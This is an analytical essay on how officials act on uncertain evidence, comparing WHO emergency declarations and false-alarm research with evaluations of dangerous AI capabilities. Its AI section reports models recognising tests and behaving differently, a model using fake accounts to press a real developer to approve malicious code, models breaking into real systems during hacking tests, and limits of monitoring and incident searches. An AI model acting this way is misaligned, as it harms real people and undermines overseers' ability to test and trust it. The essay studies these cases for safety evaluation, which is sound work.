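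*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) extended the comparison to 101 statements up to November 2023. In 2009 the H1N1 committee advised declaring a PHEIC at its first meeting, although it wanted more information about how the virus was spreading. The MERS committee treated the lack of sustained spread between people as a reason not to declare, but in January 2020 the COVID-19 committee did not at first advise a declaration even though people were infecting one another. In July 2019 the Ebola committee also cited the need to make the world "take notice", which is not one of the criteria.

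Both studies rely only on the official statements, which exaggerates the problem. Mullen and colleagues note that the first Zika statement did not mention a risk of international spread or a need for a coordinated response. But WHO's lawyer had put both points to the committee members, and they had considered them.

Different advice on similar evidence can also be correct. Yellow fever already had an effective vaccine, so declaring an emergency over it may have added less than declaring one over an unexplained cluster of birth defects. In the model, that means a lower B and a higher threshold. But the committees did not explain their decisions this way, so outsiders cannot tell whether they treated two outbreaks differently for a good reason or arbitrarily. Mullen and colleagues recommend that every statement give the evidence for and against each criterion being met. It would be at least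 as useful for statements to estimate what a declaration would achieve.

Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the global responses to H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika. They concluded that political delays slowed the responses more than poor surveillance did, according to York University's *York U research explains why global responses to pandemics are too slow* (2018). They found that the global response was faster when the disease was new, when Americans were among the infected and when the outbreak did not coincide with holidays, but no faster when the disease was more severe or threatened more people.

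B should depend strongly on severity and the number of people at risk, and not at all on holidays. If the pattern is general, the timing of responses has had little to do with the benefits of acting. But three outbreaks are far too few to establish that, and the 2026 Ebola outbreak did not fit the pattern. It spread undetected for months, and then a declaration came within two days.

The published reasoning has improved. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein calculate that the average statement grew from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards. They identify the 2022 emergency over mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, as the first in which a committee clearly discussed all three criteria. Its members disagreed, and at the first meeting the committee advised against a PHEIC. Tedros declared one after the second meeting. According to Hemmat and colleagues, this was the first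 time a Director-General had overruled a committee. The statements set out the arguments, so outsiders could see what the members disagreed about. When the committee advised ending the emergency in May 2023, it did not go through the criteria in the same way.

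## Checking whether false alarms weaken later warnings

Many people who issue warnings worry that a false alarm makes people less likely to heed later warnings. If they are right, a false alarm does harm beyond the disruption it causes at the time. That later harm is part of F in the threshold formula, and it can matter a lot. If F were zero, the earlier threshold of 14% would fall to 5%.

WHO has declared too few emergencies to test whether false alarms weaken later warnings. Most of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States. About three quarters of these warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

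### Tornado warnings and what people did

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed more than 20,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm rate, after allowing for differences such as storm strength. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical gap between an area and the average.

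Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter. Some areas might have both more false alarms and more deaths for another reason, such as tornadoes that are hard to see coming.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done, interviewing 804 by telephone within about a month of 17 tornadoes or warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted. Trainor and colleagues estimated that where the false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of doing anything were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were 39% lower. But the response rate was only 11%, and they urge "significant caution" about the result.

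A much larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither the false-alarm rate in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person had acted on a warning. But the average false-alarm rate was about 87%, and almost a third of the participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. With rates this high, the effect of a few more false alarms may be hard to detect.

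### Why the results conflict

People don't know how often the warnings they receive are false. Lim and colleagues' participants guessed on average that 39% were false, less than half the true figure, and people in counties with more false alarms did not guess higher. In the telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10. Studies of the actual false alarm rate therefore measure something different from studies of the perceived rate.

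Recent research on floods in Japan has the same problem. *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) examines the actual false alarm rate in 127 municipalities hit by the 2018 floods. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 997 residents of the Kyushu region, and *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* covers 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo.

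| Study | Effect of a higher actual rate | Effect of a higher perceived rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not studied |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | None found |
| Lim and colleagues | None found | Slightly more protective action |
| Kotani and colleagues | More deaths, injuries and property losses | Not studied |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Not reported | Less evacuation |
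| *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio* | Not studied | None found |

Three of the four results on the actual false-alarm rate support the claim, but the Japanese one is weak because Kotani and colleagues had no record of earlier warnings in each municipality. They inferred the rates from figures for four prefectures during the 2018 floods themselves.

Results on perceived false-alarm rates are inconsistent. In the oddest result, people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act on warnings. Acting on warnings may have caused that perception, since someone who shelters at every warning has more chances to notice that nothing happened.

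People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen. 35% described a warning with no good basis, and a few of them thought forecasters were lying. Official statistics count a warning as a false alarm even if a tornado misses the warned area by only a mile, but a resident who saw the damage next door may think the warning was right. Such near misses could explain why people's estimates of false alarm rates are so far below the official ones.

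Many people are also glad when nothing happens. Lim and colleagues' participants reported much more relief than anger after a false alarm. 58% said it would make them more likely to follow the next warning, although 38% said they would second-guess it. In Kyushu, a high perceived rate of false alarms discouraged evacuation less among people who felt good about them.

These studies concern repeated warnings, while a health emergency is more like a single alarm. On 26 October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system issued its first public alert, to more than a million people, after mistaking a planned military explosion for an earthquake. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most were still willing to follow the system's advice. But Kotani and colleagues cite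 a Japanese survey in which even one false tsunami alarm could make people less willing to evacuate. Both surveys asked about intentions, which may not match what people do.

The evidence suggests that frequent false alarms probably do some harm, but there is little sign that one false alarm ruins the next warning. Governments, unlike households, have their own experts who can read the evidence behind an alarm.

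### Testing whether fewer false alarms would help

If false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings, officials could set a higher threshold for issuing them, as Roulston and Smith proposed. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this idea in a laboratory in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, and LeClerc (2014) gives the details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The analysis covered 354 students, who each managed a town's roads for 60 imaginary winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze, so salting cost less on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

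Most of the students received advice from a computer program. The experimenters varied how likely freezing had to be before the program recommended salt:

| Program recommends salt at | Recommendations that were false alarms | Average expected cost of the students' choices, per night |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,020 |

Students did worst when the program gave the most false alarms. But among students who received only advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their choices, their trust or how closely they followed the program. This was a limited test, because the higher threshold reduced false alarms by only four percentage points.

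Telling students the probability of freezing helped more. At the 20% threshold, the choices of students who received only advice matched it 11% more often than the choices of students who never saw it. Adding the probability raised that figure to 20% and cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. A probability may protect trust because a warm night after a 30% forecast of freezing does not look like a mistake.

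### Whether the 2009 influenza emergency was a false alarm

Margaret Chan declared the first PHEIC on 25 April 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus was spreading in Mexico and the United States and early reports suggested that it was killing many young adults. On 11 June WHO raised its pandemic alert to the highest level. The virus then spread around the world but proved much milder than officials had feared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, similar to an ordinary influenza season, though more of the victims were young.

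After the complaints of overreaction and the suspicions about drug companies, WHO's member states had a committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg review the response. Like the earlier Council of Europe inquiry, the committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, and it objected to the secrecy over the Emergency Committee's members. It also criticised WHO for lacking a clear measure of severity. WHO's alert levels described how widely the virus was spreading, but much of the public took the highest level to mean that the virus was exceptionally deadly.

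So the 2009 alarm resembles a near miss more than a false alarm. There was a pandemic, and nobody could be sure in April that it would be mild. The confusion over severity was more avoidable, and it led people to mistake a correct statement about the virus's spread for a wrong prediction about deaths.

### Whether that criticism delayed the Ebola alarm

WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August 2014, five months after the outbreak took hold, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO needs urgent change to tackle health crises* (2015). The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. Cheng and Satter reported in *Emails* (2015) that WHO staff had raised the possibility of declaring an emergency two months before the declaration.

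Two independent panels condemned the delay. One, led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, found "significant and unjustifiable delays", according to Daily Maverick. Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine convened the other. Ashish Jha, who directed the Harvard Global Health Institute, called the delay WHO's "most egregious failure", according to Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015).

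There is documentary evidence that the criticism over influenza was one reason. The NZ Herald reported that a panel of 19 specialists had seen internal memos in which WHO feared criticism if Ebola turned out to be mild, as H1N1 had. Stocking's panel also listed fear of getting it wrong among the causes.

But the same memos showed that WHO did not want to upset African governments, and Stocking's panel also blamed poor risk assessment and worry about the economic effects on affected countries. CMAJ (2015) adds that WHO had severely cut the staff of its African regional office and failed to heed their warnings. Nobody has shown how much of the delay came from the memory of 2009, so it is conjecture that WHO would otherwise have acted in time. Chan had also declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, so the criticism had not stopped WHO from declaring emergencies altogether.

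Even if fear of criticism caused much of the delay in 2014, this was not the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop heeding warnings after false alarms. The officials responsible for the warning hesitated to give it, and when they did, many governments took it seriously enough to restrict travel against WHO's advice.

Experiments suggest that this hesitation is common. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers. The studies found that people hold back warnings about unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. People were more reluctant when they were the only one warning and when the evidence was speculative, which is close to the position of a Director-General facing a new disease. The paper suggests letting experts warn anonymously. A Director-General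 can't do that, but committee members could submit anonymous estimates of the danger, and WHO could publish the range.

### Whether the Ebola delay made WHO quicker on Zika

Eighteen months after the Ebola declaration, Chan declared the Zika emergency before anyone had proved that the virus harmed babies. Criticism over Ebola may have influenced this decision. The best evidence is Chan's remark that people would otherwise ask why WHO had not acted, which shows that Chan was thinking about blame for inaction. But Chan might have acted just as early if the Ebola delay had never happened.

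The earlier delay over Ebola may have influenced the Zika decision, but it did not make WHO consistently quicker to declare emergencies. Its committees advised against declaring one over MERS in September 2015, two months after Stocking's panel reported, and over yellow fever in 2016. In 2018–2019 a committee advised three times against declaring one over Ebola in Congo.

### Trust lost through missed alarms

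Staying quiet can also damage an institution's reputation. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied both kinds of error in tornado warnings. According to Kotani and colleagues' summary, people who thought either error was common trusted the US National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less willing to act on its next warning.

Missed alarms can also make people more afraid of the hazard. Kotani and colleagues also cite a survey conducted after deadly landslides in Hiroshima in 1999. It found that a disaster without a warning raised people's estimate of the danger when they next received one, while a false alarm lowered it. This may be why Kotani and colleagues found no clear increase in flood damage where warnings had missed more floods.

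After the Ebola delay, critics questioned whether WHO could handle emergencies at all. Kelley Lee, a member of the Harvard and London panel, said WHO had been "starkly exposed as incapable", according to CTV News' *Politics, trade worries slowed UN Ebola response*. The late declaration was only part of the reason for this criticism. According to the United Nations' *After Ebola outbreak, expert panel urges ‘unified entity’ within UN health agency*, Stocking's panel was surprised that responders took until August or September 2014 to recognise that they needed surveillance, community work and medical care at the same time.

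Avoiding false alarms can also mean missing more real threats. American forecasters reduced their false-alarm rate from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, but the share of tornadoes they detected fell from 75% to 58%, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Some of the tornadoes they missed were very weak, so the loss was smaller than it looks. Still, Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that the Weather Service cannot reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

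### When a successful warning looks false

False alarms are harder to identify for epidemics than for tornadoes, because a warning can prevent an epidemic but can't affect whether a tornado touches down. For example, Uganda quickly controlled Ebola in 2026. If the virus had not killed thousands next door in Congo, many Ugandans might have concluded that their government had overreacted.

An official whose alarm was wrong can also claim that the response prevented the harm, so the claim needs checking. One test is the share of infected people who died. Tracing contacts and closing schools reduce the number of infections but do little to make each infection less deadly. H1N1 killed a small share of the people it infected, so its mildness was mostly due to the virus rather than the response.

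Another test is to compare places that responded differently, such as Uganda and Congo, though the war in Congo makes that comparison imperfect. It also helps if officials publish a forecast of what will happen with and without action. Researchers' forecast of 1,133 microcephaly cases in north-east Brazil was badly wrong, but because it gave a number, people could see the error and look for its cause.

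### How to word a warning

People generally keep responding after false alarms if they understand the basis for the warnings, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026). UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also recommends openness to maintain trust. In a health emergency, openness means stating what experts know, what they suspect and when they will review the decision. The 2016 declaration did some of this by describing Zika as only a possible cause.

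A warning should also describe spread and severity separately. In 2009 WHO could have said that a pandemic was under way, that most patients were recovering, and that the virus might still become more dangerous.

Giving a probability is useful, but a low probability given alone can discourage people from taking a worthwhile precaution. In an earlier version of the road-salting experiment, students who saw a chance of freezing of about 17% to 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was the better choice. LeClerc found that low probabilities worked better when combined with explicit advice. In health emergencies, too, it can make sense to act on a danger that will probably never materialise. WHO might say, for example, that a virus has a one in five chance of spreading widely, and that countries should start testing now because testing is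 inexpensive and starting late could lead to many deaths.

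## Judging uncertain evidence that an AI system is dangerous

WHO's committees judged outbreaks that had already made people ill. Evidence about AI often comes before anyone has used a model to cause harm, because developers and outside specialists run capability evaluations. These test whether an AI system can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A worrying result shows that harm is possible, but whether it happens also depends on who gets the model, what they want and what other obstacles they face.

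### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists such as virologists and hackers try to get dangerous help from a model. In novice trials, researchers give some non-experts the model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a task such as laboratory work. Incidents are cases where a model has done something harmful or helped someone else do it.

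| Evidence | How it can hide a danger | How it can exaggerate one |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Vague instructions or too few attempts make the model look weak | Tidy tasks are easier than real work |
| Expert probing | Experts look for the dangers they can think of | An expert may fill gaps that would stop a novice |
| Novice trials | Small trials miss real effects | The model may help with steps that were never the main obstacle |
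| Incidents | People may not notice or report them | People may blame AI for ordinary faults |

Trials that measure whether a model helps novices complete laboratory tasks come closest to testing what people fear, but small trials often miss real effects. Suppose that 10% of novices can finish a task with the internet alone and 30% can do it with a model's help. A trial with 20 people in each group would fail to find a statistically clear difference more than half the time, even though the model tripled the success rate. Testers also can't let participants make a real pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes or stop partway, and somebody has to judge how hard the missing steps would be.

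### Why a failed test is weak reassurance

A model may fail a test because testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong software tools or too little time, or because they made too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a task in 3% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 74% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who tries a hundred times has a 95% chance of at least one. This matters most for hacking, where an attacker can lose almost nothing by failing, and less for biology, where each failed attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

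Tests also become too easy. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR 2026). The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR concluded that the tasks could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task, and Anthropic had supplied a little more evidence that progress was roughly on trend.

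That judgement is reasonable, but it depends much more on interpretation than a plain failure on easy tasks would. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, was warning that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

High test scores can also overstate what a model can do in practice. A model that can break into a quiet test network may fail against a network that people are defending. *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, points out that METR, best known for measuring how long a software task can be before models start to fail, had also rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that tests usually leave out. No model in that comparison succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones,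 but it is worth checking for a similar gap each time a model is assessed.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a virus, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Models can behave differently in tests and in real use, which complicates safety testing, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. In March 2026, METR (2026) raised this as a possible weakness in Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work.

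In a hacking test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved them or they had recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models would behave well in either case, so repeating the same test can't show which explanation is right. Testers would need a test that the model can't tell from real use, or a way to see what it has inferred about its situation.

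A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If the models believed the testers, the break-ins are weaker evidence that they would knowingly attack a real company. The break-ins still show that the models had the skill to do so, and that a false belief about their surroundings could make them dangerous. Anthropic at first put too much weight on the configuration error. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it told Congress in a letter that the error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back.

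### Precautions taken before anyone was sure

Developers have acted on uncertain evidence of danger since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generated unusually fluent text, and published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

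Delaying GPT-2's release probably didn't prevent much abuse. Two other researchers had published a model of the same size in August, and no wave of abuse followed. The alarm about GPT-2 therefore looks false, though it seems to have done little harm. Machine-written spam did become a nuisance later, when models were far better.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its written policy requires these safeguards if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. They make it harder to steal the model or to misuse it for catastrophic harm, including with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun work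 on the safeguards in advance because it expected one of its next models to need them.

The International Health Regulations do not specify what the Director-General should do when the experts cannot tell whether an outbreak meets the definition. Anthropic's rule settles that question in advance, in favour of caution. It works only because the precaution caused little disruption. Customers could still use Opus 4, although some biologists with honest questions may have been refused more often. If the rule had required Anthropic to withdraw every model it was unsure about, the company would have had a strong motive to rule out danger quickly.

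In July 2025 OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI classed it as "High" capability in biology, which it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. One employee said that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

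*Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the company's tests, found that the new system performed much like earlier models such as o3. If that is right, either the earlier models deserved the same treatment or something other than test scores changed OpenAI's mind. It may have been the agent's ability to act on a computer as well as answer questions, which a test of biological knowledge would not measure.

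OpenAI classed GPT-5 the same way a few weeks later and gave nearly the same explanation. Repeating the precaution was sensible, since nobody had ruled out the danger. But if every new model gets the same label for the same reason, outsiders can't tell from the label whether the danger is growing. WHO's temporary recommendations at least expire after three months, so somebody has to review the evidence again.

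Withholding a model is a much more expensive precaution. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let selected organisations use it first to fix their own systems. Mowshowitz records that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the delay among the company's costly choices, along with biological safeguards that followed "concerning results" in novice trials.

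The decision drew two objections. Beth Barnes of METR noted that a company has an obvious commercial incentive to play up what its models can do. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that keeping a powerful model for internal use is itself risky, and urged Anthropic to release some version of it. Barnes's point supports having outsiders check such claims, but it applies less to a company that is giving up sales. Barak's is harder to answer, because a model that only its developer can use may still do harm inside the company, where fewer people can notice it.

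Incidents have also prompted restraint. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

### A low risk that the evidence could not confirm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had by 15 July. It judged that misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. It also listed ways it might be wrong, for example that the models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believed.

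METR responded in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They relied only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

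These two judgements are compatible. A doctor can believe that a patient probably doesn't have cancer and also that the scan was too blurry to rule it out. Whether to act depends on how probable the danger must be for a precaution to be worth taking. If that threshold is 3%, the precaution is justified at a risk of 5% but not at 1%, though people might reasonably call either risk "low". The threshold may be well below 3% for a catastrophe, because the precaution could avert an enormous loss.

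Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to safeguards or training. This makes the agreement less reassuring, because it depends on knowing the limits of what models can do, which testers are finding harder to measure. That reason will no longer apply as models improve. The MERS committee also relied on a property of the threat itself, the virus's low reproduction number, but that virus changed little for years.

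METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion about a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research so much that people lose track of the risks. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers. By then, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026), Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

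Anthropic shared a great deal of private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of it had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers learned METR's conclusion but could not check most of the reasons for it. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards on this basis. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence to argue about what it means.

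### Counting attacks on PHP

Evidence from events still requires people to decide which events to count and what caused them, even though it looks more solid than test scores because something has happened.

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place. TechTarget reported in December that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others had temporarily restricted access to their sites. According to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), Japanese banks went offline, although German, Dutch and Japanese officials said no attack had yet worked.

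Over the next week, security companies published numbers that measured quite different things. The table lists counts from Constantin, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and two articles by Greig (2026), *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* and *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*.

| Published | Finding | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
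| 22 October | Amazon had seen attempts since 17 October | Some attackers knew of the flaws before the fixes came out |
| 22 October | Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts | How many attacks people were trying |
| 26 October | One researcher had recorded 35 break-ins to decoy servers | The flaws could work on servers set up to make attack easy |
| 29 October | GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks | Some attacks were working |

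Some reports blurred these differences. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, calls the activity of 17 October "exploitation", though it consisted of attempts. The security company Sophos announced a successful attack, then withdrew the claim. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency and retracted that two days later. By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation. On 29 October the security company Dream alleged that a Chinese group had used the flaws to breach servers affiliated with the US government, which would be a serious but targeted attack rather than mass exploitation.

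Restricting access was still reasonable. On 21 October nobody knew how hard the flaws were to use, and a website that goes offline for a few hours until it installs a fix loses far less than one that attackers take over. Later evidence also supports the worry: most early attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, but within days the security company Trail of Bits said it had one that worked on ordinary server settings, which it kept private. We can't tell from the number of successful attacks whether the mass attack failed to appear because the flaws were hard to use or because so many people installed the fixes quickly.

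### The outages of November 2026

Three weeks later, seven well-known organisations had outages within a week. Microsoft's came first, on 11 November. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had outages on 16 November, followed by Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that this series of outages set off panic buying.

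*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) collects the companies' explanations for the outages. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Companies have reasons to deny being hacked, but explanations that name different, specific faults are more convincing than a shared denial. A cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but nobody has connected it to the outages.

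Seven outages in a week may look like too many for chance. Whether they are depends on how often large outages normally happen, as it did with microcephaly in Brazil. If they happen independently, the chance of at least one such week in a year is very sensitive to the usual rate:

| Usual number of outages per week | Chance that some week in a year has seven or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 21% |
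| 3 | 83% |

The count also grows once people start looking. Brazilian doctors found more babies with small heads once they had started measuring, and a sign-in problem on Marriott's website would hardly have made national news in a quiet week.

The outage had one indirect link to AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's systems had failed to restart after staff installed fixes prompted by the PHP alert. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which is consistent with his account. If Clayton is right, AI helped to find a flaw, staff rushed to fix it after the warning, and the rushed fix knocked out a network for classified messages. It would then be a mistake to count the outage as a sign of a new AI danger, because the precautions taken after the October alarm caused it.

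An emergency declared over this cluster would have rested on much weaker evidence than the 2016 emergency over an unexplained cluster of birth defects. The birth defects had one suspected cause, Zika, which was visibly spreading, whereas most of the failures in November 2026 already had separate, ordinary explanations.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that wait for proof may leave people unprotected, but those that act early may adopt measures that don't work or that block useful technology.

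Deciding whether to act on uncertain evidence or wait for more is easier when a release can be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it next month if the evidence of danger grows, so waiting keeps most of the benefit of acting now. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, people can copy them and nobody can recall them. A government or company should therefore ask for much stronger evidence of safety before weights are published than before a release it can reverse.

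Some measures also ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Giving outside testers access to the system and searching old records for incidents would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. The Zika committee's call for a standard count of birth defects was useful for the same reason.

### Compared with counting cases of disease

| | Disease | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | Brazil's rule for small heads could flag 178,000 babies a year | "Exploitation" of PHP covered both failed attempts and break-ins |
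| Hidden cases | In 2013 doctors had probably missed most MERS cases | Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents |
| Tests for the wrong thing | The usual Ebola test missed the Bundibugyo virus | Testers look mainly for dangers they already know |
| Reaction to the test | None | Some models recognise tests |
| Who holds the evidence | Governments, which must report to WHO | Mostly the developer |
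| Age of the evidence | The MERS virus changed little in years | Developers replace models within months |
| Experiments | Researchers may deliberately infect people only in tightly controlled trials with consenting volunteers | Testers can run the same model thousands of times |

Anthropic's search for incidents resembles the search for undetected patients. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

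That is fairly reassuring, and few health ministries could search so thoroughly. But a method that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four known incidents about 6% of the time, and this method's designers already knew what those four looked like. The search also covered only harm that involved the internet, and it used a model to review the conduct of models from its own family.

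The main advantage in judging evidence about AI, shown in the last row of the table, is that testers can run experiments. Researchers took years to work out how often Zika harms a fetus, because they could only watch what happened to women who had caught it. Testers can give an AI model the same task a thousand times, change one instruction and see what difference it makes. However, they need the developer's cooperation for the most informative experiments, and the results may not hold for the next model.

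A single positive result is also stronger evidence about an AI model than about a disease. One patient who infects 30 others is weak evidence about MERS in general, because patients differ so much. Copies of an AI model are identical, so if one copy completes a dangerous task without hidden help, every copy has some chance of doing so. An epidemic takes weeks to grow from one case to thousands, which leaves time to collect more data. But a popular model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, so there may be little time between the first convincing evidence and widespread use.

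## Deciding whether to declare an AI emergency

Nobody has the power to declare an international AI emergency the way WHO's Director-General can declare one for disease. Existing powers would cover some of the harm an AI system might do. If someone used a model to make a pathogen and it caused an outbreak, the Director-General could declare a PHEIC, because the International Health Regulations apply to diseases of any origin. But if an AI program broke into power stations in several countries, no official would be responsible for deciding whether that was an international emergency.

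### Who can raise an alarm now

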